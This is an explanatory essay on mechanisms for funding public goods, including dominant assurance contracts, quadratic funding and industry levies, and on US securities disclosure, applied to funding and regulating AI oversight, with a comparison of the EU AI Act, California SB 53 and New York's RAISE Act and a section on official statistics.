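A fundraiser who can't rely on generosity can change the rules for giving. For example, if a campaign fails, the fundraiser can return the pledges or even pay people for having made them. A sponsor can also multiply small gifts. Economists designed these schemes to give even selfish people a reason to contribute.

### Refunds when a campaign falls short

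In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) imagines a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. Some residents may refuse to help because they hope to free-ride, and others only because they fear wasting effort on a dike that ends up too low.

Under an *assurance contract*, the organiser goes ahead only if pledges reach a set amount and otherwise returns the money, so contributors don't risk paying towards a project that fails for lack of funds. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) showed that under certain conditions this rule can lead self-interested people to pay for a public good. Most crowdfunding campaigns for public goods use the same rule.

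Suppose ten clinics use the same diagnostic model, and a $600 test of it is worth $100 to each of them. An organiser asks each clinic to pledge $70 and will run the test only if all ten do. If they all pledge, each gains $30, and no clinic can do better by backing out. But a clinic that expects another to refuse has no reason to pledge, and a little paperwork would be enough to deter it, so the campaign will fail if every clinic expects it to.

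### A bonus for pledging

Tabarrok's solution is a *dominant assurance contract*, which refunds pledgers and pays them a bonus if the campaign fails. For example, the organiser might promise each clinic its pledge back plus $5.

| What the other nine clinics do | Gain from pledging | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | $30 | $0 |
| At least one refuses | $5 | $0 |

Pledging is now each clinic's best choice whatever the others do. So all ten pledge, the organiser never pays the bonus, and the $700 covers the test with $100 left over. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards the cost, which here is $60 per clinic.

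The contract works because every clinic is *pivotal*, meaning that the test won't happen without it, so no clinic can free-ride. This also makes the contract fragile, because if one clinic overlooks the email, there is no test and the organiser owes the other nine $45.

An organiser could guard against this by requiring only nine pledges, which still bring in $630. The clinics' choices then look different.

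| Other clinics that pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | $30 | $100 |
| Eight | $30 | $0 |
| Fewer than eight | $5 | $0 |

A clinic that expects all the others to pledge now does better by staying out. If exactly nine pledge, no clinic wants to change its decision, but there is no obvious way to choose which one gets the free ride. If the clinics can't coordinate and each pledges with the same probability, that probability settles at about 83%, and the test goes ahead only about 46% of the time. Without the bonus, the figures would be 79% and 36%, and the clinics could also settle on nobody pledging. The bonus therefore still helps when the organiser doesn't need every clinic, but it no longer guarantees that the test goes ahead.

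### When valuations are private

The organiser in this example knows what the test is worth to each clinic. Tabarrok also analyses the case where only the contributors know what the good is worth to them. If these values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the most profitable contract requires pledges from about half the people. This contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

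The organiser's revenue is an even bigger problem. Suppose the $50,000 evaluation from the earlier example is worth anything from $0 to $40 to each of 10,000 people, with an average of $20. By Tabarrok's formula, the most an organiser can expect to collect, after paying bonuses, is the valuation of the least interested pledger, times the number of pledges required, times the chance that exactly that many people pledge:

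$20 × 5,000 × 0.008 ≈ $800

The evaluation is worth $200,000 to everyone together, yet the organiser can't expect to raise even 2% of its cost. With so many people, each knows that their own pledge will almost certainly make no difference, so the bonus has to be about as large as the pledge to attract them. The campaign fails about half the time, and the bonuses paid when it fails use up nearly all the money raised when it succeeds.

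A LessWrong post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, likewise concludes that these contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. If the organiser knew of 10,000 people who each valued the evaluation at more than $5, it could ask them all for $5, but the campaign would fail if even one of them forgot to reply.

Dominant assurance contracts therefore seem best suited to one-off tests for a few large customers, such as hospital chains that use the same model, because an organiser can estimate what a test is worth to each of them and make sure they all reply. Tabarrok also shows that if only pledgers can use the good, pledging is the best choice however many pledges the organiser requires. An evaluator could use this by giving pledgers the results six months before publishing them, but patients at other hospitals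 would then get no warning of any problems until publication.

### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) report an experiment with 280 students in groups of ten. The students had two minutes to pledge to either or both of two projects and could see the others' pledges as they came in. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars in pledges and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own valuation.

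| Rule if the campaign failed | Campaigns that succeeded | Average bonuses paid per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 0 |
| Refund and 20% bonus | 60.5% | 21.4 |
| Refund and 20% bonus on pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 12.8 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly usually failed, because students who saw little cooperation early were less likely to pledge later. When the bonus applied throughout, many students waited to pledge. Half of the campaigns that got close enough for one student to complete them reached that point only in the last ten seconds, which left little time to coordinate. Limiting the bonus to the first minute encouraged students to pledge earlier and reduced the cost of failed campaigns.

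Cason and colleagues argue that bonuses can pay for themselves. If a project costs 273 to produce and the target is 300, the organiser earns an average of 16.4 per campaign with the early bonus and 15.4 without a bonus. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the bonus may only cover its own cost. The better reason to offer it is that more projects get funded.

All the projects in the experiment were worth far more than they cost, so the results don't show whether bonuses also help bad projects succeed. Bonuses may even help people tell good projects from bad ones. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) point out in *Signaling Quality* that organisers with strong projects are less likely to have to pay the bonus and so more likely to offer it.

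A newer experiment tested bonuses for projects that need several participants but let others profit by staying out, as in the example with nine clinics. Participants owned assets that were worth more together. A sale went through only if enough owners agreed, but those who held out could earn more. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), the bonus led to 35% more sales by the second half of the sessions, and the sale went through nearly twice as often. Bonuses can therefore work even when pledging isn't everyone's best choice.

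Refunds may matter less for projects that are useful even when they miss their target. *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) reports an experiment in which every contribution brought some return and reaching a threshold brought more. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. If an evaluator can run smaller tests with less money, donations are still useful when the campaign falls short, so donors have less need of a refund guarantee.

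### Quadratic funding

*Quadratic funding* uses a sponsor's money to multiply small gifts. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that a project should receive

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ is the first person's gift, c₂ the second's, and so on for all n donors. A hundred gifts of $1 bring the project (100 × 1)², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. A single gift of $100 brings it (√100)², which is just the original $100.

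The formula offsets free-riding by rewarding broad support. If 100 people share the benefit equally and give equal amounts, a small increase in one person's gift raises the project's funding by about 100 times that increase. The donor gets only a hundredth of the added benefit, but the larger funding increase makes up for this.

More generally, donor i increases their gift until

bᵢ′ = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)

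where bᵢ′ is what another dollar of funding for the project is worth to donor i. The right-hand sides add up to 1 across all donors, so the marginal benefits do too. This is Samuelson's condition, since another dollar of funding costs a dollar. No central authority has to ask people what the project is worth to them, because their gifts reveal it.

Under quadratic funding, each of the 10,000 people would need to give a twentieth of a cent to raise the $50,000 for the evaluation. Their contributions would total $5, and the sponsor would pay the other $49,995. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that for widely supported goods, the mechanism mainly serves to find out what people want. It still needs a large funder, but it helps that funder decide what to support.

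Sponsors also have limited budgets, so Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only part of the match. If the sponsor pays a tenth of it, the 100 gifts of $1 bring in $1,090 instead of $10,000. Funding for projects with many supporters then stops growing when another dollar would still produce roughly $10 of benefit.

A sponsor can also divide a fixed pool in proportion to what the formula would award, as *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) describes. Suppose the pool is $10,000, and one project receives 100 gifts of $1 while another receives 200. The formula would award them $10,000 and $40,000, so they get $2,000 and $8,000 from the pool. A gift to one project reduces the other's share of the pool, and the proof that quadratic funding is efficient no longer directly applies.

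### One donor with a hundred accounts

Anyone who can pose as many people can exploit the formula. A donor who opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each counts as 100 supporters, so her $100 brings the project $10,000. If she owns the project, she makes a $9,900 profit. Buterin and colleagues assume that the sponsor can tell citizens apart, but they acknowledge that citizens may collude.

Real people can produce the same result by agreement. A project's owner could pay 100 friends $10 each to donate $1, spending $1,000 in total to receive $10,000. Checking identities wouldn't prevent this, since every donor is a real person.

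This is a serious weakness for AI oversight, because some of the organisations that evaluators examine have thousands of employees. If 1,000 employees of a developer each gave $1 to an evaluator known for gentle reports, the evaluator would receive $1 million under the formula. If the sponsor had a fixed pool, much of this would come at the expense of stricter evaluators. The employees might sincerely prefer the gentle one, so the sponsor couldn't easily call it fraud.

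### Gitcoin's rounds

Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and other shared tools, has used quadratic funding since 2019, mostly for projects connected to the Ethereum blockchain. According to Gitcoin, its first 23 rounds distributed tens of millions of dollars. It held the quadratic part of its 24th round in October 2025 with the donation platform Giveth. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports that 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 software projects and that Gitcoin supplied $300,000 in matching funds, about $8 for every dollar donated.

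The larger competition had a $200,000 matching pool and a limit of $10,000 per project. Ten of its 55 projects reached the limit, so they received half of the pool. The limit stops a popular or dishonest project from taking most of the money, but it also overrides the formula for the projects with the most support. Donors seem to have favoured a tool they already knew. According to Gitcoin, the project with the most donors was Human Passport, which helps websites check that an account belongs to a real person.

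Gitcoin used the same kind of check, matching only donations of more than $1 from people with a high enough Passport score (*GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*). This makes fake accounts more expensive, but it doesn't stop real donors from coordinating. We also can't tell from the rules how much cheating got through.

By this round Gitcoin had added other methods to quadratic funding. Gitcoin's *Announcing* (2025) set out a budget of $1.175 million of its own money and $632,500 from other funders, divided between several methods. One method, with a budget of $350,000, combined prediction markets with about 500 assessments by 50 evaluators to judge 98 software repositories. Some parts of the round continued into 2026.

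*Mapping Problems to Capital*, an analysis of the same round, suggests why Gitcoin wanted other methods. It found that quadratic funding doesn't reliably cover critical work that is slow to show benefits, needs a lot of coordination or is hard to explain. Much of AI oversight fits this description. For example, few donors will be excited about paying someone to read a company's logs for six months. A benchmark or an incident database has a better chance of being funded, because the researchers and programmers who use it already know how useful it is to them.

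### Taxes that reward honest answers

In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out how a group could get its members to say honestly how much they value something, by taxing those whose answers change the group's decision. Suppose three hospitals are considering a $60,000 evaluation and would share the cost equally.

| Hospital | Value of the evaluation | Gain after paying $20,000 |
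|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| B | $5,000 | −$15,000 |
| C | $10,000 | −$10,000 |

The evaluation is worth $65,000 to the three of them, so it goes ahead. Without hospital A's answer it wouldn't, because B and C together would lose $25,000 if it did. A therefore pays a tax of $25,000, the loss its answer imposes on the others. B and C pay no tax, because removing either one's answer wouldn't change the decision.

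A still comes out $5,000 ahead. If it claimed the evaluation was worth only $40,000, the total would fall below the cost and A would get nothing. If it claimed $90,000, it would pay the same tax, since the tax depends only on the others' answers. A therefore does best by answering honestly, and so do B and C, for the same reason.

Two hospitals can avoid the tax by exaggerating together. If B and C each claimed that an evaluation was worth $1 million, it would go ahead even if one of them changed its answer, so neither would pay the tax. The group also can't simply refund the tax to its members, because they might then change their answers to increase the refund. B has to pay $20,000 for something worth $5,000 to it, so the group needs the power to make its members pay.

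Buterin and colleagues report that variants of the system have succeeded in laboratory experiments, though other researchers consider it impractical. A group of insurers or hospitals with binding membership rules might be able to use it to decide which evaluations to buy. A whole country seems unlikely to manage this, because most citizens don't know what an evaluation is worth to them and so couldn't report its value accurately.

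### Lotteries and prizes

John Morgan showed in 2000 that a lottery can raise more for a public good than asking for donations. Each ticket helps everyone by adding to the fund, but it also lowers the other players' chances of winning. The second effect partly cancels the first, so people have less reason to wait for others to pay.

In the four-player game in which each token returns 0.4 to every player, selfish players contribute nothing. Suppose a sponsor offers a lottery prize of 16 tokens, and the money from one-token tickets goes into the fund. If each player buys five tickets, one more ticket is worth 0.4 tokens from the fund and 0.6 from a better chance of the prize. That equals its price, so no player gains by buying more. The fund receives 20 tokens, compared with 16 if the sponsor had donated the prize money directly.

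This advantage almost disappears when each person's share of the benefit is tiny. A dollar spent on the $50,000 evaluation returns $0.0004 to the giver, so people who care only about their expected payoff buy tickets almost entirely for the prize. A $10,000 prize would sell only about $10,003 worth of tickets. To raise $50,000 after paying the winner, the lottery would need a prize of about $167 million. Real lotteries raise money anyway, probably in large part because people enjoy gambling, which has little to do with how much they value oversight.

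A prize for finished work addresses a different problem, that a sponsor may not know who can do the work. If a sponsor offers $200,000 for a test that reliably detects a dangerous capability, five equally good teams might each spend up to $40,000 trying to win it. The sponsor still has to put up the money but pays only if a team succeeds, though much of the teams' effort may be duplicated. Prizes suit benchmarks and evaluation methods, where the best single result serves everyone. They suit routine reviews less well, because judges can't easily tell a careful review that found nothing from a careless one.

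### Paying for capacity that has to last

All the voluntary schemes depend on what people already know. A citizen who has never heard of the city's AI system won't pledge money to have it checked, so there is no gift to match. A refund bonus might attract people who know nothing about the project and only want the bonus. A sponsor could set aside part of its budget for experts to spend on problems that the public hasn't noticed, but the experts would then choose the problems.

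Oversight also requires staff and skills that last, whereas assurance contracts work best for a single purchase. Suppose an incident archive needs $1 million a year and raises it through a new campaign each year. If each campaign had the 67% success rate of the best version in the 2021 experiment, the archive would have about a 14% chance of lasting five years. With refunds alone, its chance would be less than 2%. Real campaigns may do better than the experiment, in which students had two minutes to decide, especially once an archive has loyal users. But staff who expect to lose their jobs after one failed campaign will look for other work. An endowment would avoid annual campaigns, but it would need to be $25 million at a 4% return.

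A *levy*, a compulsory charge on the companies in an industry, is better suited to continuing costs. American cattle sellers have paid $1 a head since the 1980s towards promotion and research for the beef industry. A levy of 0.01% on AI revenues of $100 billion would raise $10 million a year, enough for ten such archives. Companies couldn't free-ride, and nobody would have to find out how much each one valued the archive, though somebody would still have to set the levy's rate.

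The main danger is that the companies paying the levy will influence how the money is spent. Cattle sellers all gain from advertising that makes beef more popular, but AI developers may lose from research that exposes faults in their products. An industry-run fund would have reason to prefer training courses and general guidance to investigations. A regulator could spend the money more independently if companies couldn't threaten to withdraw it. Similar levies already pay for the bodies that set accounting standards and inspect auditors in the United States.

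## Compulsory disclosure in securities markets and its use for AI

Anyone, not just investors, can read the accounts of an American listed company for free on EDGAR, a government website. Suppliers use them to decide whether to sell on credit, and journalists and rival companies read them too. Congress began requiring companies to publish this information with the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. Several recent AI laws also require developers to report, so about ninety years of experience with securities rules can help show what makes compulsory reports useful.

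### Reports, auditors and penalties

The 1933 act requires a company that sells securities to the public to register the offering and give buyers a prospectus that describes its business, finances and risks. The 1934 act created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and extended disclosure to securities that people already trade. A listed company now files an annual report and three quarterly reports. It also has to report any major event, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, normally within four business days.

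Companies report in a common format. Since 1973 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, has written the accounting rules, such as when a sale counts as revenue. Companies also attach machine-readable tags to their figures, so an analyst can compare the debts of 500 companies without opening each document.

An independent accounting firm audits a company's annual accounts, but the company pays the firm, which creates the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings. To limit this conflict, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had independent directors choose the auditor and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. In 2024 its inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in about 39% of the audits inspected. Inspectors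 deliberately look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

The penalties fall on individuals as well as companies. Chief executives and finance chiefs certify the reports, and face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. Under the 1933 act, buyers can sue over a false registration statement without proving intent to deceive. They can also sue directors, underwriters and auditors who failed to investigate properly, which gives people other than the managers a private reason to check the statement.

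### How levies pay for the standards and the inspectors

Until 2002 the FASB depended partly on donations from accounting firms and companies, the organisations that had to follow its rules. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced the donations with a compulsory levy on listed companies, roughly proportional to their market value, and created a similar levy to fund the PCAOB.

The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the levy covered the whole budget and fell on companies worth $70 trillion in total, a company worth $10 billion would pay $50,000. Shareholders bear this cost through the companies they own.

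A levy stops companies from threatening to withdraw their money, but it doesn't protect the inspectors from politicians. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have folded the board into the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

### Why companies might disclose too little

The law professor John Coffee argued in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984) that research on companies resembles a public good. An analyst who discovers that a factory is failing can't stop others from acting on the news once her clients start selling, so she collects only part of its value and does too little research. Analysts also duplicate one another's work. If 20 of them each spend $50,000 estimating a figure that the company could publish for $10,000, they waste $990,000.

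Coffee also doubted that managers would voluntarily disclose enough, because their interests differ from those of shareholders. Managers who plan to buy the company, for example, gain if investors undervalue it.

A company's disclosure can also help investors value other companies. Suppose ten chipmakers depend on the same customers. A detailed report costs a chipmaker $3 million, saves it $2 million by making capital cheaper, and saves each of the other nine $500,000. The report is worth $6.5 million to the industry, but no chipmaker will publish it voluntarily. If the law makes all ten report, each spends $3 million and saves $6.5 million. If each report cost $8 million, the same law would leave each chipmaker $1.5 million worse off.

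Admati and Pfleiderer (2000), in *Forcing Firms to Talk*, analyse a more general model in which firms choose how precise their disclosures are. They show that voluntary disclosure is often socially inefficient, and that minimum precision requirements and subsidies sometimes improve welfare, but not always. They also find that a firm's policy can jump abruptly when low precision has almost no value but high precision has a great deal. A small subsidy might therefore have no effect in one industry and a large effect in another.

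### Doubts about compulsion

George Stigler criticized the SEC's record in 1964. He compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, measuring each group's returns against the market's for up to five years. Buyers of new issues did little better after the SEC was created. The later returns varied less, but Stigler thought the rules might have kept risky new companies out of the market. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman soon disputed his data and his interpretation. The 1920s and the 1950s also differed in many ways besides securities law.

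George Benston's 1973 study of the 1934 act compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales figures before the law required it, about three-fifths of his sample, with those that had not. The act should mainly have affected the second group, but he found no noticeable difference in how the two groups' shares responded. This is reasonable evidence that the act did little for the companies it forced to disclose. But if the new disclosures helped investors value every company on the exchange, as the chipmakers' reports do, both groups would have gained and the comparison would not have shown it.

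Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel accepted in 1984 that companies ignore the benefits their disclosures bring to investors in other companies. But they doubted that regulators know how much disclosure to require, and they thought large companies might welcome rules whose fixed costs hurt small rivals more. Like Grossman and Milgrom, they expected good companies to disclose voluntarily. They thought a general argument about public goods couldn't justify a particular rule unless someone showed that the rule was worth its cost.

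### What happened when the rules changed

The 1934 act left out companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange. Congress extended the requirements to the larger ones in 1964. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares the companies that the law affected with listed ones that already complied. Shares in the most affected companies rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the first proposal until the law took effect, the extra gain was between 11.5% and 22.1%.

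Investors evidently valued the requirements, which counts against Benston's conclusion. The result is weaker evidence that society gained, because part of the rise may have been money that insiders could no longer take from other shareholders. It also measures what disclosure was worth to the disclosing company's owners, while the public-good argument concerns its value to everyone else.

Many countries adopted International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules, in or around 2005. This allowed researchers to separate the effect of better standards from the effect of stricter enforcement. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) covers 56 countries from 2001 to 2009 and records whether and when each one changed how it enforced reporting rules. It measures liquidity, meaning how cheaply investors can trade a share.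 Dealers who fear that the other side knows more than they do leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, so better information should make trading cheaper.

Liquidity rose by 18–23% in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which tightened enforcement when they adopted International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). This saved investors between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in trading costs for the average company. Countries that adopted IFRS without substantially changing enforcement showed little benefit, even if their legal systems were strong.

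Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. The new mandate changed little for companies already using IFRS voluntarily, yet their liquidity rose in the countries that tightened enforcement and not elsewhere. Liquidity also rose in Japan, which strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS. Christensen and colleagues caution that other reforms, such as changes to audit regulation, may have contributed, and that good standards might still be a precondition for effective enforcement. An earlier study, *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, also found benefits only where companies had incentives to be transparent and legal enforcement was strong.

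These results suggest that a standard template for AI safety reports would achieve little unless somebody checked what developers wrote in it. But compulsory audits also have drawbacks. Breuer (2021), in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?*, compared industries where size thresholds made reporting and audit mandates apply to different shares of firms. Reporting mandates spread ownership among more investors and increased competition, while audit mandates only added a fixed cost that deterred smaller entrants. An audit requirement for AI would therefore do the least harm if it applied only to developers large enough to absorb the cost.

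### Enron's published accounts

The energy company Enron filed its reports on time, and Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, approved its accounts. Enron hid much of its debt in separate entities it had set up. Accounting practice let a company leave such an entity off its balance sheet if, among other conditions, an outside investor had put in at least 3% of the entity's assets. Enron designed deals around that figure. Some failed the test, but others met it while leaving Enron with most of the risk. Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later.

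The investor Jim Chanos read Enron's published reports in late 2000 and noticed that the company earned only about 7% before tax on its capital, probably less than the capital cost. He also couldn't understand the notes on Enron's deals with entities run by one of its executives. He bet against the shares and made a great deal of money when they collapsed. Compulsory disclosure had given him the figures, but he studied them because he could profit from doing so.

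A developer could comply with an AI law the way Enron complied with the 3% rule, by publishing a long safety framework that commits it to very little or by defining its tests so that its model passes. Auditors who check only whether the documents exist would approve either.

### Looser rules in 2026

Quarterly reporting was still compulsory in November 2026, but the SEC has proposed to let companies choose half-yearly reports instead. The United States had half-yearly reporting between 1955 and 1970. Persson (2026) warns in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* that more options may make reporting less standardised. An investor comparing two airlines might find that only one had published figures for the spring.

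The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, whose members read the reports, oppose the proposal for half-yearly filings. They argue that it would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Accounting professors in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) conclude that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The PCAOB has proposed a rule change that could make raising capital easier for companies that switch to half-yearly reports (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*).

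The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants lighter rules to help reverse the fall in the number of companies listed on American exchanges, from roughly 7,800 in 1997 to about 4,700 today. A company can avoid most disclosure duties by staying private, so heavy requirements may leave the public with detailed reports on fewer companies. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects some of the reforms to be final in early 2027 but doubts that they will all outlast the current administration.

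Another SEC proposal, from May 2026, would exempt more companies from having an auditor confirm that their internal controls work. About 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, but they account for only 6.5% of the market value of publicly held shares. Exempting small companies seems a sensible way to economise if harm is proportional to investors' money. It would be a poor approach for AI, since a small developer's system could do a lot of damage to people who had never invested in it.

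The PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that requires the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Its disciplinary powers survived a challenge by two anonymous auditors in a federal district court in September (Plotnick 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, one of them called the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). But the PCAOB's legal authority covers auditors of company accounts, not auditors of AI systems.

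### How the AI laws compare

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | US securities rules | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
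|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies with publicly traded securities | Most providers, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Developers of the most computing-intensive models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers as in California |
| What they publish | Audited accounts, quarterly reports, notices of major events | A summary of the training data | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework |
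| Deadline for reporting incidents | Normally four business days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | Private auditors, whom the PCAOB inspects | The EU's AI Office, which can test models | No compulsory auditor | No compulsory auditor |
| Largest fines | No single maximum | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

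For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion, whereas California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. California and New York leave enforcement to the state, so private parties can't sue as investors can over a false prospectus. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, but the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects from large cases, which gives insiders a strong private reason to come forward.

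Securities law defines reportable events broadly because investors need to know about anything that might change a share's value. SB 53 defines incidents more narrowly. Its loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, so an agent breaking into a website like the Medicare portal might not count. But the law does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which could reveal some problems before they become incidents.

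Reports published under SB 53 must state how far outside evaluators took part, so a developer can apparently comply by stating that none did. Illinois's SB 315 is closer to the accounting model because it calls for independent auditors to check large developers. California's AB 1405 provides for auditors to enrol with the state and for people to report auditors' misconduct. Under SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, state-approved private bodies would certify AI systems, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries. That gives developers a reason to seek an audit, but they would prefer the certifier that was easiest to satisfy unless somebody inspected the certifiers, as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms.

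New York has gone furthest towards funding AI oversight through a levy on developers. The RAISE Act's oversight office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which covers its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises, and the office can charge large developers in a similar way. The EU pays for its AI Office from the general budget, although it charges the largest online platforms a supervisory fee under a separate law.

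### What AI reports don't have

Financial accounts are useful partly because money is a common unit. An accountant can subtract a loan from the value of a warehouse and compare the result with another company's. A biased loan refusal and a security flaw have no common unit, so an AI safety report can't combine them into a single total. Some harms do have a price, and insurers could estimate the expected cost of a faulty code change. But a single figure for a whole AI system would depend mostly on how its author valued the harms that have no price.

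Financial records are also easier to verify than an AI developer's logs. An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank, and can ask customers whether they owe what the company claims. Outsiders often have no records to check a developer's logs against. Cloud providers could confirm how much computing power the developer used, and website owners could confirm visits from its agents, but neither could say what happened inside the model.

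Shared measurement rules would help even without a common unit. Suppose two developers each report that their model gave harmful answers to 1% of test questions. If one used plain questions and the other hired experts to write misleading ones, the second model is probably much safer. FASB-style rules could specify who writes the questions, how many a test needs and when to replace them. American accountants began writing formal standards in the late 1930s and still revise them, so AI developers are unlikely to have settled rules soon, especially because AI systems change much faster than physical assets such as warehouses.

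The supply of trained auditors is another bottleneck. Accountants pass exams, hold licences they can lose, and learn on thousands of routine audits. An enrolment scheme like AB 1405 can record who the AI auditors are, but it can't create more of them. If a law requires audits before enough experts exist, auditors may settle for checking paperwork.

The hardest part of securities disclosure to copy for AI may be its readership. Investors have money at stake in each company, and professional bodies defend the reports they rely on. Investors in an AI developer would read its safety reports for signs of lawsuits or lost sales, but harm to outsiders would matter to them only if the developer had to pay for it. Those outsiders seldom know that the reports concern them.

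Compulsory insurance, which Catalini and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would give insurers a financial reason to study developers' reports closely, because they would have to pay for the damage AI systems cause. They could refuse cover if the reports were vague. They would still ignore any harm for which nobody could successfully claim, including most of the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

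## Official statistics as a state's means of measuring society

Company reports each cover one company, so they can't show how many people are out of work, how fast prices are rising or how much a country produces. Governments run statistical agencies to measure these things, and everyone can use the results for free. Something similar could supply part of the shared knowledge that AI oversight needs.

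### Why governments collect the numbers themselves

An unemployment figure is a public good with a high fixed cost, because an agency has to interview tens of thousands of households every month to produce it. Private firms also publish economic figures, but they often rely on official data. For example, the payroll company ADP estimates American private employment each month from its clients' records, which it weights using the government's count of jobs.

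Users also need a single figure that none of them chose. Suppose a landlord and a tenant agree to raise a monthly rent of $2,000 in line with inflation. If the landlord could use an index that shows 5% and the tenant could use one that shows 2%, they would argue over $60 a month.

The state can also require people to answer. Filling in a questionnaire contributes to a public good, but it takes a household's time and hardly changes the national result. When Canada's government made the detailed part of the 2011 census voluntary, the response rate fell to 69%, from about 94% in 2006, and the agency withheld results for more than a thousand small communities because the data were too unreliable. A later government made the detailed form compulsory again in 2016, and about 98% of households responded.

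### From freight cars to national accounts

In the early 1930s, American presidents had to judge the Great Depression from share prices, the number of loaded freight cars and incomplete figures on industrial output. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette, who wanted more federal spending, got the Senate to ask for estimates of national income. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), the government, trade associations, large businesses and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit, contributed to the resulting report.

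The state was not the first to supply estimates of national income, since the NBER had already published some going back to 1909. But the state had records that nobody else could get. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), which anyone could buy for 20 cents, credits the tax authority with special tabulations of companies' returns and also draws on questionnaires to doctors, dentists, engineers and accountants.

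Simon Kuznets, the NBER economist in charge, measured income in two ways. *Income paid out* is what individuals received, including wages, interest and dividends. *Income produced* adds what businesses saved or subtracts what they lost. Kuznets (1934), in *National Income, 1929-1932*, gives these totals in billions of dollars:

| | 1929 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Income paid out | 81.1 | 48.9 |
| Business savings | 1.9 | −9.5 |
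| Income produced | 83.0 | 39.4 |

Income produced fell by 53%. Some of this was due to falling prices, and Kuznets estimated that the fall in real terms was between 30% and 40%. The breakdown showed that wage earners had suffered most. In the basic industries, total wages fell by 60% and total salaries by 41%, while income from property across the economy fell by only 30%.

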